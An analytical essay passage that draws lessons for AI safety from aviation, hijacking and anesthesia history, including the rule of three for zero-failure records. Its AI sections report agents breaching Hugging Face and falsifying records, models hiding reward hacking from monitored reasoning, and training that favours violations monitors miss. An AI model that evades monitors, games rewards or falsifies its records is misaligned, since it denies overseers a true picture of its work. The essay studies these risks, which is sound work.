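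Because blame determines the penalty, companies also have a reason to conceal evidence or direct attention elsewhere. According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, Boeing emphasized the pilots' role after the Lion Air crash and did not disclose its test pilot's slow response. But Boeing had begun leaving MCAS out of manuals before anyone died, when the pressure came from airlines that wanted cheap training. The airlines were well informed about price and fuel use but not about MCAS, and Boeing won sales by meeting the demands they knew to make.

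There is still good evidence that markets have some effect. Chalk tried to separate the costs that regulators and courts impose from those that come from customers, and concluded that regulators and courts did not account for all of the manufacturers' losses. Boeing's example may also have hastened the A320 recall. But the losses of 2019 and 2020 were not enough to fix Boeing's own production problems. When the FAA audited production of the MAX after the Alaska Airlines incident in 2024, Boeing failed 33 of 89 tests. Market pressure also did not ground the aircraft after the first crash, and most of the costs that followed the second came from a grounding that regulators ordered.

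### Pressure on AI companies

AI companies' customers can switch suppliers more easily than airlines can. Airlines wait years for an aircraft and have only two large manufacturers to choose from, while a business can often switch to another developer's model within weeks. If customers know a model is unsafe, they could punish its developer faster than airlines punished Boeing.

Many people use AI through another company's product and may not know which model it runs on. Even users who know about a fault may like it, as many liked ChatGPT's flattery. The people harmed may also not be customers. Passengers have reason to care whether their airline's planes crash, but when OpenAI's agents breached Hugging Face in 2026, the victim was another company, and an OpenAI subscriber could have been satisfied with the service.

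The commercial damage from that breach is hard to measure. OpenAI's shares did not trade publicly at the time, so economists could not run an ordinary event study. Developers hold the figures on canceled subscriptions and contracts, and customers change models for many reasons, including price and new releases. At large public companies such as Google's parent, Alphabet, an AI incident may affect too little of the business to show clearly in the share price. The robotaxi company Cruise closed after a serious crash that it did not fully describe to regulators, but its business depended on a permit that they could withdraw.

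In October 2026 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) sent Anthropic and OpenAI subpoenas of more than 50 pages each, according to *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic over rogue AI safety incidents* (Stanciuc, 2026). The agency wanted documents on security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy, and planned to make senior executives testify. On the same day eight states sued OpenAI under consumer protection laws. Later that month Axios reported in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* that Anthropic had warned of significant costs and possible changes to its models' design.

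These cases could become expensive, but a subpoena is a demand for evidence, not a finding that anyone broke the law. The FTC is using its power over unfair or deceptive treatment of consumers, which is better suited to cases where a company has exaggerated its product's safety than to cases where its agents have harmed a bystander. Subpoenas for incident records can also discourage developers from keeping such records, so regulators would have to penalize missing records as well as bad ones.

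Insurance would be harder to arrange for AI than for aviation. Insurers can set an airline's premium using decades of accident records, and most of those accidents destroyed only one aircraft. Insurers of AI have a short record to work from, and the models it covers soon go out of use. One fault in a popular model could also bring claims from thousands of customers at once.

Even if blame were assigned perfectly and customers were fully informed, a company could not lose more than it owns, so bankruptcy caps D in Savage's model. Boeing could pay for two crashes and a 20-month grounding. But if an AI system did damage many times greater than its developer's value, the developer would pay no more than if the damage had just bankrupted it, so it would have no extra financial reason to prevent the larger disaster.

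## Concorde: what few accidents and few flights can show

Boeing's 737 MAX crashed twice within five months. Concorde, the supersonic airliner that Air France and British Airways flew across the Atlantic, by contrast carried passengers for more than 24 years before its first fatal crash. On July 25, 2000, Air France Flight 4590 caught fire while taking off from Paris and crashed in nearby Gonesse, killing all 109 people on board and four on the ground.

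Concordes had made 83,941 flights by the time of the crash, according to BEA's *Accident on 25 July 2000 at La Patte d'Oie in Gonesse (95)*. The crash raised the type's fatal accident rate from zero to 12 per million flights. Boeing's *Statistical Summary of Commercial Jet Airplane Accidents* (2004), which includes Concorde's later flights, gives a rate of 11.36 hull losses (aircraft destroyed or damaged beyond economic repair) per million departures. This was the highest rate of any type in the summary, and the average for all the jets was 1.65.

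Concorde's accident rate jumped so much on July 25 because the plane had made so few flights, not because it had become more dangerous. The Airbus A310 had made 2.8 million flights by then. The world's airlines made about 33 million jet flights in 2025, according to Boeing's *Statistical Summary of Commercial Jet Airplane Accidents* (2026), so they now make more flights in a day than Concordes did in 24 years.

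### Fifty-seven tire failures

Five minutes before Flight 4590 took off, a Continental Airlines DC-10 dropped a strip of titanium about 44 centimeters long on the runway. One of Concorde's tires hit the strip and burst. According to the BEA, a piece of tire weighing perhaps 4.5 kilograms struck the underside of a full fuel tank, and the fuel it displaced burst the tank open from the inside at another spot. The escaping fuel caught fire, and both left engines lost thrust.

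Concorde's tires had burst or deflated 57 times before the 2000 crash. Twelve of these events damaged the wings or tanks, and six of those punctured a tank. Tires failed about once every 1,500 flights, compared with about once every 100,000 on the Airbus A340, although airlines probably did not report every A340 failure.

The worst of these earlier events happened at Washington's Dulles airport on June 14, 1979. Two tires failed during takeoff, and debris punctured three fuel tanks, which leaked four kilograms a second until the crew landed 24 minutes later. Air France had three more tire failures on takeoff from US airports in the next 20 months. The NTSB's *Safety Recommendation(s)* (1981) called all four events "potentially catastrophic". After the first two, French authorities required a tire inspection before every takeoff. Air France also advised crews to leave the landing gear down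 if they suspected a burst tire, but the crews in the last two events raised it anyway.

Aérospatiale, Concorde's French manufacturer, studied the risk after the Dulles incident. When regulators certified Concorde, the chance of two tires bursting together was estimated at less than once in ten million flight-hours. Aérospatiale now thought it could happen up to 100 times as often. But it considered the fire risk limited, because it expected debris to make only small holes. After tests in 1980, engineers decided the underside of the wings did not need protection. Regulators instead ordered stronger wheels and tires and a system to detect low tire pressure. Tire failures on takeoff then became much rarer.

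| Period | Flights | Tire failures on takeoff | Failures per 10,000 flights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1976–1981 | 24,052 | 13 | 5.4 |
| 1982–1994 | 42,628 | 8 | 1.9 |
| 1995–2000 | 17,261 | 1 | 0.6 |

The BEA warns that the numbers are small but accepts the fall in tyre bursts as evidence that the changes worked. Learning from near misses made bursts less common, but it did not make a burst less dangerous to a full tank. Nobody reopened the question of protecting the wings, because later incidents had not revealed any particular weakness in the structure. None of the 57 incidents had burst a tank open or started a fire.

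Three weeks after the crash, BEA and its British counterpart recommended suspending Concorde's certificates of airworthiness, because a burst tire was a simple event that could happen again. Concorde returned to service in November 2001 with linings inside some of its fuel tanks and new tires, and retired in 2003.

### The rule of three

A short calculation shows how much a clean record can prove. Suppose that every flight has the same probability p of a fatal crash, and that a crash on one flight does not affect the chance of a crash on another. The probability of n flights without a crash is then (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest crash rate that is reasonably consistent with a clean record, we can look for the value of p at which so long a record would occur only 5% of the time:

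(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is almost exactly −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

Under the rule of three, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate after n independent trials without a failure is about 3/n. If the true rate were higher than that, a record with no failures would have had less than a 5% chance of occurring. This doesn't mean there is a 95% probability that the rate is below the bound, because that probability would also depend on how likely we thought various rates were before we saw the record.

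On the day before the crash, the upper bound on Concorde's fatal crash rate was 3/84,000, or 36 per million flights. Boeing's 2026 summary gives an average of 0.52 fatal hull losses per million departures for all jets since 1959. Concorde's 24 years without a death were therefore consistent with a crash rate almost 70 times the average.

The crash raised the upper bound much less than it raised the headline rate. With one failure instead of none, the 3 in the formula becomes about 4.7, so the bound rose from 36 per million to about 57. One crash also doesn't prove that Concorde's true risk was as high as 12 per million. An airliner with average risk would have had about a 4% chance of at least one fatal crash in that many flights. But given how often Concorde's tires failed, bad luck alone is a poor explanation.

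The rule also applies to the tire failures. After 57 failures without a serious fire, the upper bound on the chance that the next one would cause such a fire was 3/57, or about 5%. In the late 1990s a tire failed about once every 3,000 flights, so at that upper bound there would be a disaster about every 57,000 flights. Nobody could have known that the true risk was that high, but the record gave no good reason to believe it was acceptably low.

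### Three billion hours without a failure

By the rule of three, it takes about three billion flight-hours without a failure to support the FAA's standard of one failure per billion hours from experience alone. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would need 1,000 years to fly that many. All the jets in Boeing's statistics have flown 1.97 billion hours since 1959, so even a system that was on every one of them and never failed would not yet have enough hours.

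In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, NASA researchers Butler and Finelli examined whether testers could do better. Their target was a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour flight. Software that reliable would run for about ten billion hours, on average, before failing. Even testers running 10,000 copies at once could expect to wait 114 years for one failure.

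In practice, programmers correct faults as they find them, so software improves during testing. Statistical models can use the pace of improvement to predict the corrected program's reliability. Butler and Finelli applied one to an earlier experiment, in which a program's chance of failing on each input fell from 98% to 0.08% between the removal of its first and sixth faults. At that pace, programmers would have to remove 23 faults to reach the target. But each remaining fault causes failures less often than the one before, and the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years to cause a failure.

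Another method is to have separate teams write several versions of a program, so that one can take over if another fails. If each of two versions has a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing and their failures are independent, the chance that both fail is 1 in 100 million. But programmers who never meet may still make the same mistake, and Butler and Finelli argue that testers cannot establish independence at such low rates. Testers would have to observe how often the versions failed together, which takes about as long as testing the whole system.

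Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion using Bayesian statistics, which start from a prior belief and update it with evidence. If engineers begin with almost no idea of a program's failure rate and then watch it run for 1,000 hours without failing, they should give it only about a 50% chance of running another 1,000 without failing. Evidence of good programming practice or of success with similar products can improve the odds, but Littlewood and Strigini did not think it could close a gap of several orders of magnitude. Their argument is about what people can demonstrate, so a program may be reliable enough even if nobody can show it.

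Regulators therefore depend on engineers' analysis. In a 2025 talk, *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, Strigini said that intensive and expensive analyses of very improbable accidents are "so often wrong". The original estimate for Concorde's double tire bursts is one example.

Bishop, in *Does Software have to be Ultra Reliable in Safety Critical Systems?*, agrees that testing cannot demonstrate the failure rates that aircraft software needs, but offers a possible way around the problem. A software failure does not always cause an accident, because a pilot or another system may recover, and engineers can correct a fault after it first appears. If a program has few faults and engineers correct each one promptly throughout the fleet, the total number of accidents stays small, even if nobody could prove a low failure rate at the start. This mathematical case for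 learning from accidents requires bounded damage and corrections that do not introduce new faults.

### Ultra-safe systems

Accidents can also become so rare that they no longer provide enough information to improve a system. René Amalberti, a French physician and psychologist who studied pilots' errors, described this problem of ultra-safe systems in *The Paradoxes of Almost Totally Safe Transportation Systems* (2001). He had in mind industries, such as airlines, that have roughly one disaster or fewer per million uses.

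In a more dangerous industry, the same accident keeps happening, so investigators can prevent the next one by removing its cause. An ultra-safe industry has already removed most of the causes that could produce a disaster on their own. Its remaining accidents usually come from rare combinations of small faults, each of which occurs often without doing harm. Correcting one combination may do little to prevent the next, and investigators cannot tell from incident reports which faults will combine.

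Amalberti argued that managers nevertheless respond to each event by adding a rule or a device, and seldom remove an old one. Eventually staff cannot follow every rule and still finish their work, so they routinely break some. Supervisors then find it harder to recognize a dangerous violation. Extra devices make the system harder to understand, and people who rarely face an error get little practice at recovering from one. The pilots of Air France 447 had little such practice when their autopilot disconnected.

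The history since 2001 supports only part of Amalberti's argument. His warning about accumulating rules is more convincing than the idea that safe industries have run out of repeated failures to correct. By Boeing's figures, the fatal accident rate was 60% lower in 2016–2025 than in the previous decade, so aviation had not reached the limit of what it could learn. Some accidents also still repeat, as the MAX's did. Flight 4590 involved an unusual combination of a metal strip, a heavy piece of tire and a full tank, but Concorde's tires had been failing for 24 years.

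### Normal accidents and high-reliability organizations

Sociologists had already disagreed about whether good management can prevent accidents caused by combinations of faults. Leveson, Dulac and colleagues review the dispute in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*.

Charles Perrow developed the theory of normal accidents after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. He argued that some accidents are inevitable, or "normal", in systems that are both interactively complex and tightly coupled, however careful the staff are. A system is interactively complex if its parts can affect one another in ways that designers and operators do not foresee. It is tightly coupled if one failure leads quickly to the next, with little time or slack to intervene. Adding backups may not help, because they make the system more complex and encourage people to take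 more risks. NASA launched the space shuttle Challenger in cold weather in 1986 partly because managers trusted a second rubber seal to hold if the first one failed, but both seals failed.

Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and other researchers studied organizations that did dangerous work with few accidents, including air traffic control and US aircraft carriers, and called them high-reliability organizations. Their staff had great technical expertise, put safety first, paid attention to small problems and tried to learn from them. In an emergency, whoever knew most made the decisions and might depart from the rules. The researchers concluded that an organization can avoid such accidents if it develops the right habits.

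Leveson and colleagues, who approach safety as an engineering problem, criticize both theories. Perrow classed aircraft and nuclear weapons as complex and tightly coupled, yet they have had few of the accidents his theory predicts. He classed manufacturing as simpler and looser, although refineries and chemical plants have many accidents. He also admitted that knowing an industry's accident record might have influenced how he classified it. Against the other theory, they point out that designers deliberately made air traffic control loosely coupled by dividing the sky into sectors and keeping aircraft far enough apart for controllers to correct mistakes, so it doesn't show that good habits can overcome tight coupling. The studies of aircraft carriers took place in peacetime, when crews could delay or divert flights.

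Leveson and colleagues think the risk depends on the particular design. Engineers can often remove a hazard or loosen a connection instead of adding another backup. This seems right, and it explains much of aviation's record better than either theory. But the safer design may be slower or more expensive, so companies will not always choose it.

Short records make it harder to settle the dispute between believers in normal accidents and believers in high reliability. Leveson and colleagues point out that no nuclear weapon had detonated by accident in more than 60 years. Both sides could accept that record because, if each year counts as one independent trial, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 3/60 per year, or one accidental detonation every 20 years.

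### A billion conversations

Developers of frontier AI can count exposure in conversations, much as driverless-car companies count miles. Suppose people have had one billion conversations with a model and none has led to a certain kind of disaster, such as a terrorist making a biological weapon with the model's help. The upper bound on the rate is then three disasters per billion conversations. Even that low rate would mean three disasters a day if people had a billion conversations with the model daily.

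To support a rate below one disaster in ten years at that volume, the developer would need 30 years without one. More users would not shorten the wait, because they would add future conversations as well as past ones. Tests before release cover far fewer conversations. After 10,000 realistic test conversations without a failure, the bound would still allow 300,000 failures a day. Testers can learn more by concentrating on dangerous requests, but they then have to estimate how often such requests occur in ordinary use.

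These calculations also assume that somebody notices every failure. An airline cannot overlook a crash, but a person who gets dangerous help from a model has no reason to report it. If the developer detects only one failure in ten, the bound rises from 3 to 30 per billion.

The rule of three also requires independent trials, and a billion conversations contain far fewer than a billion independent ones. Millions of people ask for help with the same homework or the same kind of email. If the conversations fell into groups of 1,000 that were nearly identical, there would be only a million independent trials, and the bound would be three per million. Failures can also cluster in time. Once someone publishes a way around a model's safeguards, thousands of people may use it that evening, so the average failure rate from earlier days is a poor guide to the current rate.

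All copies of a model have the same weights, which creates a risk of common-mode failure. Even if the bound on failures per conversation were correct, we could not use it to work out how many might happen at once. An airline with 1,000 aircraft does not expect them all to burst a tire on the same day, but 1,000 copies of a model may make the same mistake on the same input. Using one copy to check another does not solve this. *When Failure is an Option* (Downer, 2009) describes how the guidance computer on the first flight of Europe's Ariane 5 rocket, in 1996, shut down when its software produced a number too large to handle. An identical backup took over and shut down for the same reason milliseconds later, and the rocket broke up.

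A new version of a model may behave much like the old one, but the developer cannot use the rule of three to work out how much of the old record still applies. That requires separate evidence about what has changed. GPT-4o's major updates came roughly every ten weeks in its first year. At a billion conversations a day, each version would complete about 70 billion before the next arrived. If the developer restarted the count each time, a version's record of no disasters would still be consistent with about three in another ten weeks of use.

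More flights cannot show how an aircraft will behave in a dangerous situation that none of them has encountered. Before 1982, engineers thought it practically impossible for all four engines of a Boeing 747 to fail on the same flight, and airlines taught pilots to treat any such indication as an instrument fault. That year a British Airways 747 flew through volcanic ash over the Indian Ocean and lost all four. According to Downer, nobody had considered ash. The engines restarted after the aircraft descended out of the cloud, and it landed safely in Jakarta.

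Suppose, similarly, that a model always fails in a situation that occurs in one conversation in ten billion. A billion conversations would have about a 90% chance of not including it. The situation could then become common when developers give the model a new ability, such as control of a company's computers. The record of earlier conversations would still be accurate, but it would only cover the model's behavior when it could do nothing but talk.

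## Hijackings and 11 September 2001: when the threat adapts

In 1982, a British Airways 747 lost power in all four engines after flying into volcanic ash by chance. Hijackers, however, adapt to defenses, so a defense that works this year may fail next year because they have learned to avoid it. US aviation learned enough from the hijackings of 1968 to 1972 to make hijacking rare, but on September 11, 2001, 19 hijackers exploited one of those lessons.

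### The hijacking wave

On May 1, 1961, a passenger diverted a National Airlines flight from Miami to Cuba, the first recorded hijacking of a US airliner. In *An Economic Study of U.S. Aircraft Hijacking, 1961-1976* (1978), the economist William Landes counted the hijackings that followed, including failed attempts.

| Period | US hijackings | Hijackings elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| 1961–1967 | 8 | 19 |
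| 1968–1972 | 124 | 174 |
| 1973–1976 | 11 | 56 |

In 1969, 96% of US hijackers wanted to go to Cuba. Some had political motives and others were running from prosecution, but harming the passengers would not have helped them get there. Airliners carried approach plans for Havana, and airlines told crews not to resist (Rose, 2016, *Can crime be deterred*).

*The Skies Belong to Us* (Koerner, 2013) recounts that the airlines had enough political influence to block any security measure that might inconvenience customers. The FAA's antihijacking task force, which first met in February 1969, therefore wanted a measure most travelers would not notice. John Dailey, the agency's chief psychologist, went through every American hijacking since 1961 and recorded how the hijackers dressed, where they lived and when they traveled. The FAA used such records to build a profile, and in 1970 the major airlines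 began checking passengers for weapons if they matched it. The FAA and the airlines tried to keep the profile secret, but parts of it appeared in print. Armed air marshals began riding on some flights in late 1970.

Hijackers' aims were changing too. By 1972 only 25% wanted to reach Cuba, partly because Americans had heard how Cuba treated hijackers. In late 1971 a man using the name D. B. Cooper collected a $200,000 ransom and parachuted from a Boeing 727. Nobody has found him. Seventeen more hijackers demanded money and a parachute, and all failed. Engineers modified the 727's rear door so that nobody could open it in flight.

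From January 5, 1973, airlines had to search every passenger and carry-on bag electronically. Six weeks later, the US and Cuba agreed to extradite or punish hijackers. There was one US hijacking that year.

### What deterred the hijackers

Landes assumed that hijackers weigh what they hope to gain against the chance and severity of punishment. The arrest figures seemed to fit this assumption, as police caught 80% of hijackers within a year in 1961–1965 but only 15% in 1968, when the wave began. From 1973 they caught all of them.

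To test the idea, Landes divided the period into quarters and used regression, a statistical method that estimates how one quantity varies with another while holding others constant. The regression related the number of hijackings to the recent chance of arrest, the chance that an arrested hijacker would be locked up, and the length of sentences. About half the quarters had no hijackings and therefore no arrest rate, so Landes filled these gaps with estimates. As a check, Landes analyzed the number of days and flights between hijackings. In both analyses, hijackings became rarer as punishment became more likely or more severe.

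Landes tested the view that hijacking was simply a worldwide fad that had passed, using hijackings in other countries as a measure of the fad. Half as many hijackings abroad in 1968–1972 would have been associated with 19 to 23 fewer in the US, whereas raising the chance of arrest from its average of 45% to 80% would have prevented 68 to 78. US arrests and sentences had no significant effect on hijackings abroad, as one would expect if they were deterring people in the US.

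Landes then fitted the model to the years before universal screening and used it to estimate what would have happened without screening. With the chance of arrest held at its 1972 level, there would have been 41 to 60 hijackings by the third quarter of 1976 in addition to the 11 that occurred. The searches accounted for about 55% of the reduction, by deterring people who expected to fail at the checkpoint. The rest came from the higher chance of arrest once a hijacking had begun.

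These estimates are less certain than their ranges suggest. Screening and the Cuban agreement began so close together that a regression can hardly separate their effects, and Landes gives the 1972 arrest rate as 60% in one place and 81% in the projection. But hijackings fell so far and so quickly that the measures of early 1973 very probably had a large effect.

Landes thought the cost of screening was enormous. It added about $194 million to security costs over the period, or $3.2 million to $9.3 million per hijacking prevented, not counting passengers' time. Screening would pay for itself only if a hijacking cost each passenger the equivalent of $76,718 to $219,221. This comparison was a reasonable way to judge the hijackings of the time, which usually ended with everyone alive.

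### Whether attackers moved to other targets

Landes counted only hijackings, but someone who can no longer take a gun onto an aircraft may attack something else. The economist Walter Enders said in the University of Alabama's *Researchers Use Economic Tools in Analyzing Terrorism* that terrorist groups economize on scarce resources much as businesses do. If one kind of attack starts to require more resources, they switch to a similar one.

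Enders and Sandler (1993), in *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies*, tested this on quarterly counts of transnational terrorist attacks from 1968 to 1988. They used vector autoregression, which predicts the number of each type of attack from recent numbers of all types, and so can detect attacks that tend to replace or accompany one another. They also estimated how each series shifted after governments introduced six policies. After airports installed metal detectors, skyjackings and attacks on diplomats fell, but kidnappings, hostage sieges and assassinations rose. According to NSF, the US science funding agency, Sandler concluded that attackers who target people instead of buildings may cause fewer incidents but more harm.

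This evidence rests mainly on timing, and other causes of kidnapping also changed in the 1970s. A systematic review summarized by Public Safety Canada found almost no high-quality evaluations of counterterrorism measures. The review accepted that metal detectors reduce hijackings, but concluded only that attackers may have moved to other targets.

Motive probably matters as well, since the threat of prison does little to deter someone who expects to die. Dugan, LaFree and Piquero (2005), in *Testing a Rational Choice Model of Airline Hijackings*, found that the security measures they studied significantly reduced non-terrorist hijackings but not terrorist ones.

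### September 11, 2001

By 2001 the US had gone about ten years without a domestic hijacking. The 9/11 Commission, the official US inquiry, described how the attackers got through each layer of security. Metal detectors were set to detect objects with at least as much metal as a .22-caliber handgun, and FAA rules allowed small knives. A computer profile had picked out four of the five hijackers of American Airlines Flight 11, but the only consequence was that the airline held their checked bags until they had boarded. This was a sensible precaution against a bomber who planned to stay on the ground, but it didn't stop attackers who were willing to board.

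Crews had learned to follow the FAA's Common Strategy, which was to accommodate hijackers' demands, land safely and let the police or the military take over. Decades of hijackings supported this advice, since the longer a hijacking lasted, the more likely it was to end peacefully. But those hijackers had wanted something they could get only if they survived. The September 11 hijackers wanted to use the aircraft as weapons, so cooperation and delay helped them.

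The 9/11 Commission found that an FAA presentation to airlines and airports in 2001 had mentioned suicide hijackings, but added that there was no sign of any group planning one. The Common Strategy was correct about the hijackers in the FAA's records, but the FAA could not learn from those records how a new group would use the strategy.

Flight 11 hit the World Trade Center in New York at 8:46 a.m., and a second aircraft followed at 9:03. United Airlines Flight 93 had left Newark 25 minutes late, and hijackers did not seize it until 9:28. Its passengers and crew began telephoning people on the ground, who told them about the crashes in New York. According to HeraldNet's *Passengers never got into cockpit on Flight 93*, four passengers said in these calls that they and others planned to fight. The passengers attacked at 9:57. The 9/11 Commission concluded that they never got into the cockpit,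 but the hijackers crashed the aircraft into a field in Pennsylvania at 10:03, about 20 minutes' flying time from Washington. All 40 passengers and crew died.

Twenty-nine minutes after the hijacking of Flight 93 began, the people on board abandoned the decades-old policy of cooperating with hijackers. They had learned that these hijackers intended to kill everyone, which passengers on the earlier flights did not know. The attackers had relied on passengers expecting to be released, and few passengers would expect that after 11 September. The new response lasted. When Richard Reid tried to set off a bomb on a flight from Paris to Miami that December, passengers and crew overpowered him.

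### Why old attacks predict new ones poorly

Metal fatigue does not adapt to what engineers learn about it, so past failures of a stable design predict future ones fairly well. Publishing the Comet report did not make cracks start in places that Farnborough had not tested. By contrast, in the models of terrorism that *The Trade-Offs of Counterterrorism Policies* (2023) reviews, the government chooses its defenses first and the attackers choose their campaign in response.

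Fixing a system's worst weakness can help less against attackers who adapt than against random faults. Suppose a system has three weaknesses, and attempts to exploit them succeed 60%, 50% and 10% of the time. If 30 attempts a year are spread evenly across the three, as random faults might be, 12 succeed. Cutting the worst weakness's rate from 60% to 6% reduces that to 6.6, a fall of 45%. But attackers who know the odds will make all 30 attempts on the worst weakness, and 18 will succeed. After the same repair, they will switch to the second weakness and 15 will succeed, a fall of 17%.

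In the second case, the defenders also have no earlier attempts on the 50% weakness to learn from. The rule of three puts an upper bound of 3/n on the failure rate after n attempts without a failure. When nobody has tried a weakness, n is zero and there is no bound, so its clean record is no evidence of safety.

Attackers can also collect evidence. Airlines have to tell passengers what they may carry, and anyone who flies can watch how a checkpoint works. The September 11 hijackers took surveillance flights in the months before the attack. Sharing lessons is also riskier for a security weakness than for a mechanical fault such as a cracked bearing, because a public account of the weakness helps attackers as well as airlines until every airline has fixed it.

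The example exaggerates somewhat, because real attackers have limited skill and information. Many give up when the easiest method becomes difficult, as most would-be hijackers seem to have done in 1973. Defenders can therefore gain a lot by closing known weaknesses, but they cannot assume that attacks will fall in proportion.

### The locked door and Germanwings 9525

After September 11, the FAA required airlines to fit cockpit doors strong enough to resist intruders and bullets by April 2003, and other countries adopted similar rules. On March 24, 2015, the captain of Germanwings Flight 9525, an Airbus A320 flying from Barcelona to Düsseldorf, left the cockpit while the plane was cruising. The co-pilot locked the door and set the autopilot to descend to 100 feet. The captain asked to be let in, and the voice recorder then picked up heavy blows on the door. About ten minutes after the plane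 began to descend, it hit a mountain in the French Alps, killing all 150 people on board.

The crew can unlock such a door from outside in case both pilots collapse, but a person in the cockpit can refuse them entry. Without that override, a hijacker could force a flight attendant to open the door. The designers had to decide which side of the door the danger would come from, and after the attacks of 2001 the clear answer was the cabin. The BEA found that the door was so strong that nobody could get into the cockpit before the crash.

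A similar crash had happened in November 2013, when the captain of a LAM Mozambique Airlines flight locked the co-pilot out of the cockpit and flew the aircraft into the ground in Namibia, killing 33 people. When the Germanwings crash happened, US airlines already had a crew member enter the cockpit whenever a pilot left it. EASA recommended the same practice three days later, but in 2016 it allowed airlines to decide for themselves after assessing the risks.

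A security measure can remove one hazard and create another, which people may miss if they look only at the last attack. These two crashes still do not show that the stronger doors were a mistake, because nobody can count the hijackings the doors have prevented.

The BEA also examined why the airline had not known that the co-pilot was ill. He had seen several doctors but hidden his condition from his employer. Pilots who admitted to a serious mental illness could lose their career and income, so the medical rules gave them a strong reason to hide an illness the airline needed to know about. The BEA's recommendations included better support for pilots who report such problems and ways to reduce their financial loss.

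### People who misuse AI

The nearest AI counterpart to a hijacker is someone who tries to get a model's help with a crime. Such people can test a public model's safeguards, share what works and try something else when the developer closes a gap. A count of past misuse therefore predicts future misuse poorly. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) accordingly assesses separately how well the model's safeguards withstand deliberate attack, including in cybersecurity and in chemical and biological harm.

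Developers have some advantages over airports. They can monitor use of the models they host, close accounts and change a safeguard everywhere in a day. But attackers who fail face much lighter penalties than hijackers did. Landes found that the chance of arrest strongly influenced hijackers, who faced sentences averaging almost 30 years by the early 1970s. If a model refuses a request, the user can usually ask again, and at worst may lose an account.

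Attackers can also change models more easily than terrorists can change targets. If one company strengthens its safeguards, some of its worst users will go to a competitor or download a model whose weights are public. The company's misuse figures would then improve more than public safety. Regulators would need figures from many developers to see the difference, and even those would not cover misuse of models running on private computers.

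### Training that rewards hiding a fault

Training can also make a model harder to inspect, even without a human attacker. In reinforcement learning, a developer scores a model's attempts at a task, and training makes high-scoring behavior more likely. If the scoring penalizes only the faults a monitor detects, training can favor behavior with faults the monitor misses.

Baum (2026), in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*, analyzes this incentive. In a simple version, breaking a safety rule raises the expected reward by g, the monitor detects the violation with probability q, and detection costs c. Breaking the rule pays if

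g > q × c

This resembles Landes's account of a hijacker's choice. Suppose g is 10 and c is 50. A violation that the monitor detects 90% of the time loses 35 points on average, while one that it detects 5% of the time gains 7.5. Training will tend to remove the obvious violation and strengthen the hidden one. This can happen without the model intending to deceive anyone, just as bacteria can become resistant to an antibiotic without intending to.

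Baum argues that more training can therefore make a model less safe by making it better at evading the monitor. A better monitor helps but does not remove the incentive to evade it. Extra training in good behavior may also fail if the model can recognize that training and follows the rules only during it. This argument is theoretical, and the size of the effect in practice depends on how much the model gains from violations and how many the monitor misses.

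Many AI models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of trouble. Google's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for reward hacking, or taking shortcuts to earn a high score without doing the task properly, was accidentally applied to this written reasoning. Open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

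*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes a longer passage from Google's report that makes the result more worrying. Features of the model's answers that are associated with shortcuts became 26% more common during the run. If these features track the true number of shortcuts, the number of unmentioned shortcuts roughly quadrupled. Anyone who judged the run by the written reasoning alone would have thought the problem was shrinking when it was growing.

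In a comparable run without the penalty on reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, so the penalty probably caused the change. The evidence is limited because the run was small, it was not part of training any model that Google released, and the signs in the answers are an imperfect measure. Google cites the result as an example of why it does not penalize what its models write in their reasoning.

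For a similar reason, the FAA does not use pilots' reports to NASA as evidence against them. Leaving a model's reasoning out of the scoring keeps the reasoning useful as evidence, but it may still be incomplete. Even at the start of Google's run, the model left some shortcuts out of its reasoning. *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch* (Brodsky, 2026) reports research suggesting that monitoring can fail when the reasoning is the main clue that something is wrong. Investigators therefore also need records that the model cannot change, especially since agents in the 2026 OpenAI–Hugging Face incident falsified some of theirs.

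### Most AI failures are ordinary errors

One reply is that most observed AI failures involve no attacker and no concealment. A model gets a fact wrong, misreads a document or writes code with a bug. GPT-4o's flattery was obvious to anyone who looked for it. Checking for such faults does not make them appear elsewhere, so developers can count them, correct them and count again, much as aircraft makers do.

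Google's figures partly support this, because the model openly discussed almost 89% of its shortcuts at the start of the run. Developers also seem to be making progress. In *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, Cawley (2026) wrote on December 6 about a report that the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks.

The reply is probably right about the great majority of failures, and it is a good reason to investigate ordinary errors in the usual way. It is a weaker reason to expect the same method to work for the rest. Hidden faults are less likely to be observed, so their share of observed failures understates how common they are, by an unknown amount. If testers detect less cheating, models may be cheating less or hiding it better. To tell which, testers need a check that was not used in training, such as tasks where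 they already know what an honest attempt would produce.

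## Anesthesia: fewer deaths through incident studies and monitoring standards

In the 1970s, patients under anesthesia were dying from faults that were hard to detect. A patient could stop receiving oxygen, and the anesthesiologist might not notice until the heart began to fail. Anesthesiologists responded by studying near misses, agreeing on rules for monitoring patients and installing equipment that gave earlier warnings. Many doctors now regard the specialty as a model of safety, although the evidence that these reforms saved lives is weaker than that reputation suggests.

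### How patients lost oxygen

General anesthesia makes a patient unconscious, and anesthesiologists often add a drug that paralyzes the muscles, including those that control breathing. A machine or a person then has to push oxygen into the lungs, usually through a tube in the windpipe. The oxygen can stop if a hose comes loose, the tube goes into the esophagus instead of the windpipe, or someone turns the wrong knob. A paralyzed patient cannot gasp or struggle, and brain damage can follow within minutes.

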